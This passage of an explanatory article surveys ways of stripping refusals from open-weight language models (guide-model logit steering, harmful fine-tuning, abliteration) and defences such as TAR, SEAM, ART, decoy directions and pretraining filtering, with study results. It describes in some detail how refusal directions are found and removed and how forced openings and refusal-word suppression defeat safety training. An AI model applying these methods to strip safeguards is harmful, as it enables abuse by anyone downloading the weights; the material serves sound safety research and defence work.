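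In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer called J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether the missing log probabilities were a bug. The reply was that the service was working as intended and 3.x models no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply covers only the 3.x models, and given this history, later Gemini models may not keep the same policy for long. Google's newer Interactions API also lacks the setting for requesting log probabilities, as another developer noted in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

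Anthropic has never offered log probabilities, according to O'Reilly. The company lets developers reuse programs written for OpenAI's service, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists which settings work. Anthropic's API ignores requests for log probabilities and the setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely.

Hiding the probabilities may not be enough. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed on public models that that second setting can leak information about a model's scores even when the service returns only text, and proposed a fix. Companies have also begun to restrict other controls over token choice. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom values for temperature or top_p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. According to the Chinese version of Anthropic's page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error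 if a developer changes either setting from its default, though the English version doesn't mention this.

Protection against guide models is probably a side effect of these restrictions. OpenAI and Google made their 2024 changes to stop people from extracting parameters. O'Reilly gives distillation as a reason for withholding log probabilities. In distillation, a competitor trains a new model to imitate an existing one. Log probabilities speed this up because each example shows how likely the alternatives were, as well as which word the model chose.

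### Companies that host open-weight models

Many people pay hosting companies to run open-weight models for them. These companies give users more access to log probabilities. Together AI and DeepInfra both return up to 20 alternatives for each token, and DeepInfra suggests using them to build custom ways of choosing tokens. According to Fireworks AI's *Create Chat Completion*, the default limit is five, but it can differ between deployments.

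A short list from a host has the same gaps as one from OpenAI. The host also sees the text and can filter it or close an account, so an open-weight model running on someone else's machines regains some of the safeguards of a closed model. But the host decides how strictly to apply them, and a user who dislikes its rules can switch to another host or rent a machine and run the same weights without any rules.

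Anyone who runs the weights can also set how many log probabilities the software returns. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the default limit is 20 alternatives, but users can raise it to the entire vocabulary, according to a reply in *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*. Returning log probabilities for the entire vocabulary makes generation much slower. This slowdown has little to do with steering, because a program that combines the models' logits directly doesn't have to report them.

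### What developers lose

Log probabilities are one of the few direct measures of a model's confidence in an answer. In an example by Dong, a model labels a lukewarm comment about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. It gives "neutral" a log probability of −0.0214, or a probability of 98%. "Positive" gets 0.8% and "negative" 0.4%. A developer can accept a clear result like this automatically and send closer ones to a person. Together AI recommends a similar arrangement to save money, in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over when the cheap model's confidence is low.

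Dong also describes a system that looks up documents before it answers. The average log probability of an answer was highest when the system had found the right documents, so a low average could be a sign of a failed search. The developer who started the thread about GPT-5 had used log probabilities similarly with GPT-4o, but had to give them up when switching to GPT-5 mini. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who used log probabilities to measure confidence in labels found that they disappeared whenever the model had to answer in a fixed format, which many programs use to get labels.

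Developers do lose something useful without access to log probabilities, but the loss is easy to overstate. Together AI warns that log probabilities measure certainty about individual tokens, not whether an answer is correct, and that they become less useful deep into a long response. They may also be less informative for reasoning models. Such a model has usually chosen its answer during its reasoning, so the probability can be close to 100% when it writes the answer, even if a second attempt would reach a different one.

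Developers can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This works with any service that samples at random, and it also captures variation in the reasoning. If the true rate is around 90%, asking 100 times gives an estimate that is usually within about six percentage points, but it costs 100 times as much. That might be acceptable for a medical decision, though it is hardly practical for sorting millions of emails.

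Outside auditors may have more trouble finding a substitute for a model's probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues showed that these probabilities carry a kind of signature, which customers could use to check whether a company had secretly changed or replaced the model. They argued that companies might do well to allow such checks, because the checks would give customers a reason to trust them. Comparing text can reveal a large change, but a small one is much harder to detect without the probabilities.

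O'Reilly's essay calls hiding this information a policy choice and asks companies to restore at least the 20 most likely alternatives, including for the reasoning. It adds that developers who need this information can move to open-weight models, where it is always available. This is a reasonable complaint on behalf of honest developers, who suffer nearly all of the harm. A company with a valuable closed model may still think that making it harder to copy is worth the loss of a few functions.

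### Why the restrictions stop at published weights

All of these restrictions depend on the company computing the logits. It can then change what it returns overnight, as happened to developers who used Gemini. Once the weights are public, users can compute the logits on their own machines.

OpenAI offers models both with and without this access. Customers cannot see any log probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, but anyone who runs gpt-oss-120b can see all of its logits at every step, which is the access Lu and colleagues needed to steer it with gpt-oss-20b. Changes to OpenAI's online service cannot affect copies that people run themselves. OpenAI could train a future open-weight model to refuse more firmly, but it could not hide the logits from whoever runs the model, because their machine must compute them to generate text.

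A developer that offers a new model as an online service before publishing the weights keeps these controls only until someone downloads a copy.

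## How guide models compare with other ways of removing refusals

A guide leaves the large model's weights unchanged, but anyone who has downloaded them can also remove refusals by changing them, mainly in two ways. Further training uses harmful requests paired with compliant answers to make the model more likely to comply than refuse. A model's tendency to refuse also shows up as a recognisable pattern in its internal activity, and weight editing, often called abliteration, alters the weights to suppress that pattern without such training. Both methods produce an ordinary model that people can copy and run like the original.

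### What each method does to a model

Zhao and colleagues compared a guide with further training on three 13B models. The retrained models complied with 93.7% to 97.9% of the AdvBench requests, slightly fewer than the steered models, so both methods removed nearly all refusals. The comparison did not include a retrained 70B model. The researchers used a guide because they considered training at that size too demanding.

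*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared further training with weight editing on three instruction-tuned models and three related models that reason before they answer. The figures show the percentage of 323 harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Original | After further training | After weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4 | 24.6 | 38.7 |
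| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2 | 34.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.4 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 39.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 |

On average, weight editing cut refusals by 74.4% of each model's original refusal rate on the instruction-tuned models and 29.3% on the reasoning models. Further training cut them by 62.3% and 45.3%, respectively. In percentage points, weight editing lowered the refusal rate by an average of about 69 on the instruction-tuned models and 14 on the reasoning models, while further training lowered it by about 59 and 27. Two of the reasoning models originally refused fewer than half of the requests, so they had fewer refusals to remove.

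Weight editing and further training each worked better on three of the six models. Weight editing looks much weaker on reasoning models mainly because of Qwen3, which still refused 70.6% of requests after editing. Without Qwen3, the average cuts in refusals are almost the same, at 37% for weight editing and 39% for further training.

Weight editing did much less damage to the models' other abilities than further training did. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, performance fell by an average of 2.2% after editing and 13.4% after further training. When the models summarised a discussion, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by 41 percentage points after further training but fell by nearly two points after editing.

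Halloran concludes that weight editing is far more dangerous. This may be too general, because the study used an unusual kind of further training. Other researchers had designed it to get harmful data past the checks on companies' fine-tuning services, so nearly all the training text was harmless and had nothing to do with answering questions. Training on that text could easily make a model worse at following instructions. When Nikolić and colleagues retrained their maths-refusing model on ordinary questions and answers, it kept nearly all its ability.

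Even similar kinds of training can give very different results. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, retrained a 70B reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 in many ways. One version refused only 1.7% of harmful requests and had a harmfulness score of over 93%, but the researchers read its answers and found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. They instead reported a version with a slightly lower harmfulness score that typically gave detailed answers.

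Murphy and colleagues also used the companies' own fine-tuning services to remove most refusals from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those models are now old, but the result shows that further training can work on a closed model if the company lets customers train it. Weight editing can't be used on closed models because it requires access to the weights.

None of these studies tested all three methods on the same model. Steering recovered most of a 70B model's maths ability when the guide pair was a good match, so it is unclear whether a guide preserves ability better or worse than careful weight editing.

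### Very large models and new releases

Weight editing weakens the best argument for guides, which is that few people can afford to retrain the largest models. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues had not yet retrained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. But weight editing needs little more hardware than running the model, and researchers have since used it on models of that size and larger.

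In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 models ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. The researchers work for a security company that wants models to help with authorised hacking, so they tried to remove refusals about cybersecurity and keep the others. The experiment took about 600 GPU-hours, or roughly three days on a machine with eight data-centre processors. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by at most 2.8 percentage points.

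Editing cut the refusal rate of the largest model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 100% to 7% on the cybersecurity requests in the team's own test set. On standard test sets, its refusal rate for cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%, which suggests that the edit worked best on requests similar to those the team had used to develop it.

Larger models were not consistently harder to edit. Refusals fell by 22.8 percentage points on Kimi K2 but did not fall at all on Mistral-Large, which is about an eighth the size of Kimi K2. They fell by 38.9 points on Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 on Qwen3-14B. Hadetskyi and colleagues used the same basic procedure on every model. They note that other tools can remove refusals from the resistant models, though these tools do so across all subjects at once. A model's resistance therefore depends partly on the method used.

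*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports similar results for a model with about 320 billion parameters. Before editing, the model refused 51% to 100% of requests, depending on the test set. Afterwards it refused 8% to 48%, and none of its four capability scores changed by more than one point. The remaining refusals were concentrated in a few subjects.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested whether newer models resist editing better than older ones, as they should if developers had been making refusals harder to remove. It compared five pairs of older and newer models, mostly with between 22 and 32 billion parameters. Some newer models were much harder to edit than their predecessors, but others were no harder or even easier. After the usual kind of editing, the share of refusals that remained was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher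 in the newer model of each pair than in the older one. After a newer kind of editing, it was between 26 points lower and 34 points higher. All the edits used the same limited amount of computing, so more computing might have removed more refusals.

These studies mostly measure how often a model complies with unsafe requests, which can change much more than its ability. Young cites a test in which weight editing raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but improved its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

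### One-off work and running costs

| | Further training | Weight editing | Guide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed at the start | Training the large model | Editing the large model, with enough hardware to run it | Altering a small model, unless a suitable one exists |
| Skill | Choosing data and getting the training right | Little, with automated tools | Running three models together and combining their logits |
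| Effect on ability | From slight to severe | Usually slight | Slight in maths, with a well-matched pair |
| Sharing | One altered model | One altered model | A small guide, which each user must run beside the large model |
| Extra cost per answer | None | None | About a fifth more computation for a 70B model with a 7B pair |

The extra computation and delay from a guide depend on its size and on how the user runs it. Zhao and colleagues reported that a pair of 1.3B models added only 3.7% to the computation for the 70B model, but that pair was also much less effective. The delay can be proportionally larger than the extra computation. When Liu and colleagues ran their models one after another, steering took about 1.5 times as long as using a directly tuned model at 70B, and 2.4 times as long at 13B. Running the models in parallel removed most of the delay but required three processors instead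 of one.

The extra computation from running a guide adds up quickly. Hadetskyi and colleagues used 600 GPU-hours, an average of 25 per model, including tests of several versions of each edit. A guide that adds a fifth to the computation would use an extra 25 GPU-hours over 125 GPU-hours of normal use, or about 16 hours on an eight-GPU machine. This comparison is rough, because editing a trillion-parameter model surely takes more than the average. But only one person has to make the edit, and everyone who downloads the altered model can use it without repeating the edit or running a guide.

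Copies also make an altered model hard to withdraw. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Other users had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed formats that run on home computers. Three accounts made 52% of these copies. One of the three has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs says copies made from its models still circulate.

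Automation has also reduced the skill needed for weight editing. Before November 2025, weight editing required a working knowledge of how these models process text internally. Then a free tool made it possible with a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 newly altered models published per month in the 22 months before the tool and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after.

### How common altered models are

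Estimates of the number of altered models range from about 3,500 to nearly 12,000, partly because they count different things. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from around the end of 2025, Casper described a keyword search on Hugging Face that found about 7,000. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 altered models of all kinds among more than 700,000 on the site. A May 2026 NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, put the number of weight-edited models alone at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cited research showing that weight-edited models now outnumber those altered in other ways.

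10a Labs provides the most useful breakdown because it counts originals and copies separately. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026. An AI model sorted the search results, and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The count also leaves out private copies and anything published on other sharing sites.

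A model advertised as unrestricted may still refuse requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 altered models on unsafe requests. According to 10a Labs, the altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests, while unmodified models complied with 19.2%.

Financial Times reporters used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to the Irish Times' reprint, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The article doesn't say what computer the reporters used, and the 70B model would strain an ordinary laptop even when compressed. Still, the test showed that people who are not AI researchers can now remove a large model's refusals.

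The tool's developer told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The developer has an interest in the tool's success, and one user can account for many downloads. Neither figure measures how many people use guides, because steering a model with a guide does not create an altered copy of it.

### Where a guide still helps

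Guide models and weight editing both avoid the expense of retraining a very large model. But a guide pair usually still depends on retraining or weight editing, because someone has to alter the small model first. A person who can edit a small model and has the hardware to run the large one can often edit the large one too.

A guide could still be useful for a large model that resists editing, as Mistral-Large and some of the newer models in Young's tests did, at least under the conditions the researchers used. But nobody in these studies tried both methods on the same resistant model. Guides can also have trouble with firm refusals, as they did at first with gpt-oss-120b.

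Most people don't need to alter a model themselves, because someone else soon publishes an altered version. The developer of the tool in the Financial Times test claims to have removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If that is typical of popular models, an altered copy will often be available before anyone could prepare a guide.

The delay is less clear for the largest models. Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, in July 2025. By July 2026, Hadetskyi and colleagues could compare their version with public ones that refused no more than 20% of requests on any subject, but they don't say whether those versions took days or months to appear. Most of the activity involves much smaller models, and 41% of entries in 10a Labs' data had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suits home computers. A guide might therefore be useful to the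 few people with the hardware to run a very large model, for a while after its release.

Guides also have an advantage when someone wants to steer several related models. Zhao and colleagues used the same altered 7B model to steer both the 13B and the 70B Llama 2 models, whereas the other two methods would have required altering each one. The guide may also work on later releases if their vocabulary and refusal training are similar enough. A guide can in principle steer a closed model if the service returns enough token probabilities, though few services now do. But for someone who wants a single open-weight model without refusals, downloading an altered copy is easier, and each answer takes less computation.

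## Defences that try to keep refusals in place

A developer who publishes a model's weights can protect it only by training safeguards into the weights before release, because anyone who runs the model can leave out filters or decoding rules. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that many defences against harmful retraining act during or after a customer's fine-tuning, so they work only if a company controls that process.

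Even that training gives limited protection against steering. The guide adds its correction after the large model has computed its logits, so training can change the logits but can't prevent the addition. In the earlier example, a very firm model still declined 97% of the time after steering. Doubling the steering strength squares the guide pair's effect on the odds and would lower that figure to 7%. Firmer refusals still help somewhat, because overcoming them takes stronger steering, and very strong steering damages the text. But a defence has a better chance if it also changes what the model writes once it has stopped refusing.

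### Making harmful answers less likely

Zhao and colleagues tried the most direct defence on the 13B Llama 2 chat model, which was to train it to make 200 harmful answers less likely. They used gradient ascent, the reverse of normal training, which raises the log probability of example answers. After 100 training steps, the model's accuracy on school maths fell only slightly, from 32.2% to 31.5% in one test.

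The paper's introduction says this defence reduced attack success by 20%, but its results section reports a drop of only 5 to 10 percentage points for guide steering and 20 to 40 points for attacks that change the sampling settings. The 20% figure therefore probably doesn't describe steering. Steering had worked on about 99% of requests, so the defended model would still have complied with roughly nine in ten.

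This result is weak, but it is the only direct one, since none of the other weight-based defences below has a reported test against a guide pair. More training might have helped, but a log probability has no lower limit, and pushing it down for long enough can also damage a model's ordinary writing.

### Refusing after the answer has begun

Ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed adding training examples in which the model begins to help with a harmful request and then refuses. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested this training in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) by forcing models to begin with part of a harmful answer. With 10 forced tokens, the training reduced the attack success rate on the 7B Llama 2 chat model from 33% to 1%. With 40, it reduced the rate from 35% to 10%. On Vicuna, which had weaker safety training,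 between a fifth and a quarter of the attacks still worked.

The training also made the models less useful. Llama's score on school maths fell from 15.9% to 11.6%, and Vicuna's from 24.6% to 11.0%. Llama wrongly refused 29.6% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive, up from 20.0%.

The protection keeps weakening as the forced text gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that models with this training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 forced tokens. An attacker who controls decoding can also keep interfering after the opening. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) used an attack that forces a compliant opening and then suppresses words typical of refusals for the rest of the answer. The attack succeeded on 92.6% of requests to the original Llama 2 model and 59.4% of requests to the version with the deeper training. Late refusals use much the same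 words as early ones, so an attacker can suppress them the same way.

### Answering a harmless question instead

Rachidy and colleagues propose a defence in which a model under attack answers a harmless question on the same topic, so the defence does not depend on refusal words. For example, if someone asks how to steal from a museum, the model explains how museums protect their collections.

The team started with 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as a harmless question. They then paired each request with 34 different compliant openings, which gave 3,400 training examples. Every example has a preferred answer and a rejected one, and both begin with the same opening. The preferred answer goes on to deal with the harmless question, and the rejected one with the harmful request. Preference training compares the log probabilities of the two answers:

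log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)

The shared opening adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the model can learn only what to write after that opening. This addresses the weakness of ordinary refusal training.

The researchers tested the result on 520 harmful requests, using the attack that forces an opening and suppresses refusal words. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

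| Model | Original | Deeper refusals | Strategic Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6 | 59.4 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3 | not tested | 8.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | not tested | 13.1 |

Scores on short tests of knowledge and maths changed by no more than two points. Without an attack, the models still usually refused harmful requests openly, so most users would never see a deflected answer. The 3B model's refusal rate did fall from 95.8% to 85.6%, possibly because the training also raises the probability of the whole preferred answer, including its agreeable opening.

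The test somewhat favours the defence because the attack forces the kind of opening used in the models' training. The result also depended heavily on the training algorithm. When the researchers used DPO with the same data on the 3B model, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time.

### Training against retraining

Tamper-resistant training tries to stop people from removing refusals through further training. One method, TAR, repeatedly simulates the attack. It retrains a copy of the model on harmful answers for a few steps, measures how much the copy now prefers them to refusals, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that preference. If θ stands for the original weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR minimises

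E[ L_harm( A(θ) ) ] + λ L_ordinary( θ )

The expectation is over simulated attacks. The last term, with weight λ, is there to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful retraining ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, which is the direction that increases the loss fastest, and let g_o be the same for ordinary text. An attacker's training step moves the weights by −η g_h, where η is a small step size. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on ordinary text by

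−η g_h · g_o

SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful answers and the gradient for other tasks point in opposing directions. Each training step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else.

Hossain and colleagues tested how well such defences withstand determined retraining. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models, including five with published defences. For each pairing, they searched for the most harmful result they could get without lowering the model's score on a knowledge exam by more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model complies.

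TAR lowered the worst score of an 8B Llama 3 model by 0.12. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on the exam, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from ignoring the required answer format. A developer would find it hard to justify a defence that does this much damage.

The researchers also built defended models using seven methods, none of which resisted the full set of attacks without making the model much less capable. Some helped against a short attack that used almost entirely harmless training data. A method called Booster, once tuned against that attack, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. These defences may therefore be more useful for preventing accidental damage during ordinary fine-tuning than for stopping someone who wants to remove refusals.

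Defences can appear much more durable in their developers' own tests than in tests by other researchers. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. In tests by other researchers, the best defences had lasted only several hundred steps.

### Attacks that involve no retraining

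TAR and SEAM both prepare a model to resist an attacker who trains it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested them in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) against two attacks that need no training: forcing the model to begin its reply by complying, and editing its weights to suppress refusals. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmful requests.

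| Test set and safeguard | No attack | Forced opening | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, none | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench, none | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |

SEAM offered very little protection against weight editing. TAR did better, but again the defended model was much less capable, scoring 47.4% on the MMLU exam compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

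The weight-editing figures favour the attacker because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a success if any of them complied. When they chose a single version in advance using separate requests, success against SEAM was still 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 6% and 30% against TAR. The TAR results are also less certain than they look. On a third set of requests, HarmBench, the paper reports 33% success in its main comparison and 77% in a later analysis that supposedly used the same search.

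The forced opening had surprisingly little effect on the 8B models. But this is only weak evidence that they would resist a guide, because the researchers used the same phrase for every request, while a guide responds to the text as the large model writes it.

Kuo and colleagues propose a repair called abliteration-resistant training, or ART. During training, ART edits the model's weights to suppress refusals, measures how readily the edited version gives harmful answers, and changes the original to make those answers less likely. On a 1B Gemma model without other safeguards, it cut the success rate of weight editing from 93% to 49%. It also lowered the rate when combined with SEAM (from 80% to 64%) or TAR (from 76% to 55%). The paper's summary describes the improvement as 10% to 20%, smaller than some of these reductions. With ART alone, the model wrongly refused 11% of harmless requests,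 up from none.

ART alone gave the 8B Llama model no protection against retraining. Combining it with TAR worked best overall, but retraining still succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 77% for the undefended model, and weight editing succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 99%. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust safeguard would have to remove the harmful knowledge, since all of these methods leave it in place.

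### A decoy for weight editing

People who edit refusals out of a model usually compare its average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, treat the difference as the refusal direction, and remove it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, September 2026) describes a defence that interferes with the search for this direction. It rewrites a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction.

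Suppose the refusal signal has length 1 and the decoy has length 10. The measured difference then has length √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05. Its overlap with the refusal direction is 1/10.05, or about 0.1, whereas without the decoy it would be 1. An attacker who removes the measured direction therefore removes a direction that lies almost entirely along the decoy. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general version of this bound for attackers who remove several directions. The proof covers only the overlap, so researchers still have to test whether refusals survive.

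The defence cut the standard attack's success rate to below 10% on all six model families in the main tests. On Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 85.1% to 1.8%, and the model's MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. The defence took about two minutes to apply on one data-centre processor, while comparable trained defences took between 1 and 15 hours. An automated tool that searches over many possible edits was more successful than the standard attack. It succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model.

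The defence was much weaker against an attacker who removed one direction, measured again, and repeated this up to eight times. Even against a version designed to resist repeated removal, 65% of attacks succeeded in the worst round. The best of the trained defences did only slightly better, at 58%. Adding more decoys has limited benefit because they share a fixed total strength. If eight decoys share it equally, each has 1/√8 of the strength of a single decoy, or about 35%.

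Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker does no retraining and has no copy of the undefended model. A developer can keep the undefended version of a new model private, but a website that adds decoys to its copy of an already public model can't stop people from downloading the original elsewhere.

### How these defences might fare against a guide

Decoys would probably do little against a guide pair, because steering works without locating the refusal direction and the defence is designed to leave the model's normal predictions mostly unchanged. TAR and SEAM have a similar problem, since their main mechanisms respond to a kind of training that steering with a guide does not involve. They may still make harmful answers less likely to begin with. Gradient ascent does this too, but a guide made up most of the difference.

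A large model trained with Strategic Deflection might agree to help and then answer a harmless question instead, even when a guide is used, because the guide mainly influences the start of an answer. But a guide trained to comply would still somewhat favour words that belong in the harmful answer. If the developer had also trained a smaller model to deflect, a guide pair based on it might capture the deflection and cancel it. The published tests don't settle which effect would be stronger.

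### Small models that add caution

The same arithmetic can make a large model safer. Wang and colleagues trained the 1.1B TinyLlama model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer, and used it to steer Llama 2 chat models. They combined probabilities directly instead of adding logits:

p(w) = p_L(w) + α ( p_S(w) − p_L(w) )

Here p_L comes from the large model and p_S from the small safe one. When α is between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average that gives the small model weight α.

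No single value of α worked well, because a high value made the large model much worse at maths and a low one did not make it safe enough. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the strength according to how often the small model's suggested tokens match the combined model's choices. Matches are usually frequent for ordinary questions, so the small model gets a weight of 0.3. When a harmful request makes matches less frequent, the weight rises to 0.8, and the system also considers tokens that only the small model ranks highly.

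With 20 forced tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate on the 13B model fell from 32% to 5%. The 7B model's rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests rose from 20.0% to 20.8%, a much smaller increase than with direct training. The 13B system took 29% less time per token because the small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. But accuracy on school maths fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, so a weak guide can still make a stronger model less capable.

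Other protective methods use a larger guide or one trained to be unsafe. *SafeDecoding* (2024) steers a model with a copy of itself that has extra safety training, but only for the first few tokens. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this gave the 7B model no protection when an attacker forced the opening of its answer. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes SafeInfer, which trains a related model on unsafe answers and uses it to steer the main model towards safer ones. The same unsafe model could be used to steer the main model towards unsafe answers.

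A company that hosts a model can run any of these systems on every request, and its users cannot turn them off. Someone who downloads the model, however, can leave out the guide. They can also leave out the detector in *Any-Depth Alignment*, which checks the model's internal state as it writes and kept refusal rates near 100% even after 2,500 forced tokens. A developer could train the large model to imitate its own steered answers, but this would be another form of refusal training, with the same weaknesses once the weights were public.

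### Withholding small models or changing vocabularies

Developers could also try to make good guide pairs harder to find, for example by publishing small chat models without their base versions. This would hinder researchers who compare the two versions to study what refusal training changes, as many of the experiments above do. It would also hinder people who adapt models to a specialised task or a less common language, since a small base model takes little compute to train and has no chat behaviour to undo.

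An attacker would lose much less if a developer withheld only its small base models, because Zhao and colleagues found that a retrained chat model makes a far better guide. The developer would have to withhold its small chat models too, which are the ones most people can run on their own computers. Even then, others could make a small model by cutting down a larger one, as researchers have done with Llama 2, and small models that are already public would remain available.

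Developers could instead give each size of model a different vocabulary so that the logits no longer line up, but such models can still be combined. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) showed how to do this by converting their predictions to bytes. Hayase and colleagues later cut the extra computation this conversion requires by about two thirds compared with the best earlier exact method.

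Different vocabularies would inconvenience an attacker, because generating text byte by byte is still slower. They would also inconvenience everyone else, because the usual way of speeding up a large model with a small one relies on a shared vocabulary, as does the protective guide that Wang and colleagues built.

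## Defences that remove or falsify dangerous knowledge

Removing a large model's refusals achieves little if the model lacks the knowledge that a harmful task requires. A guide pair built to remove refusals would not supply that knowledge, because its two small models differ mainly in whether they comply.

A guide trained on the missing subject could supply the fact, but then the large model contributes little. Suppose an answer depends on a fact with ten possible values, and both the large model and the untuned small model give each value a probability of 0.1. If the guide gives the right value a probability of 0.6, steering at α = 1 also gives it 0.6, so the large model adds nothing on that fact. It could still help with parts of the task that need general skill. A search tool could also supply the fact, and a capable model might work it out from other things it has learned.

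### Filtering the pretraining data

One approach is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on the full data, and others on a version without biology text that could be relevant to weapons. The test questions covered related but harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

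A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. The filter flagged documents that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. The strict version removed every flagged document. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

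The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, because always picking the longest option scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

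The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it, but had no effect on the filtered models.

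The attack used little computing power in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the proxy documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker who already has accurate documents on the subject also needs the model less.

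Filtering offers almost no protection when the information is in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models, with each question, a summary of a paper that contained the answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking helped in this case, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model. This is reassuring for single facts, but less so for tasks where the hard part is combining information from many papers.

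Filtering also works better against some harms than others. A model needs precise facts to help with a laboratory procedure, and those facts come from a small part of its training data. A model can be abusive without such facts, and earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes left models easier to attack.

### How hard the knowledge is to put back

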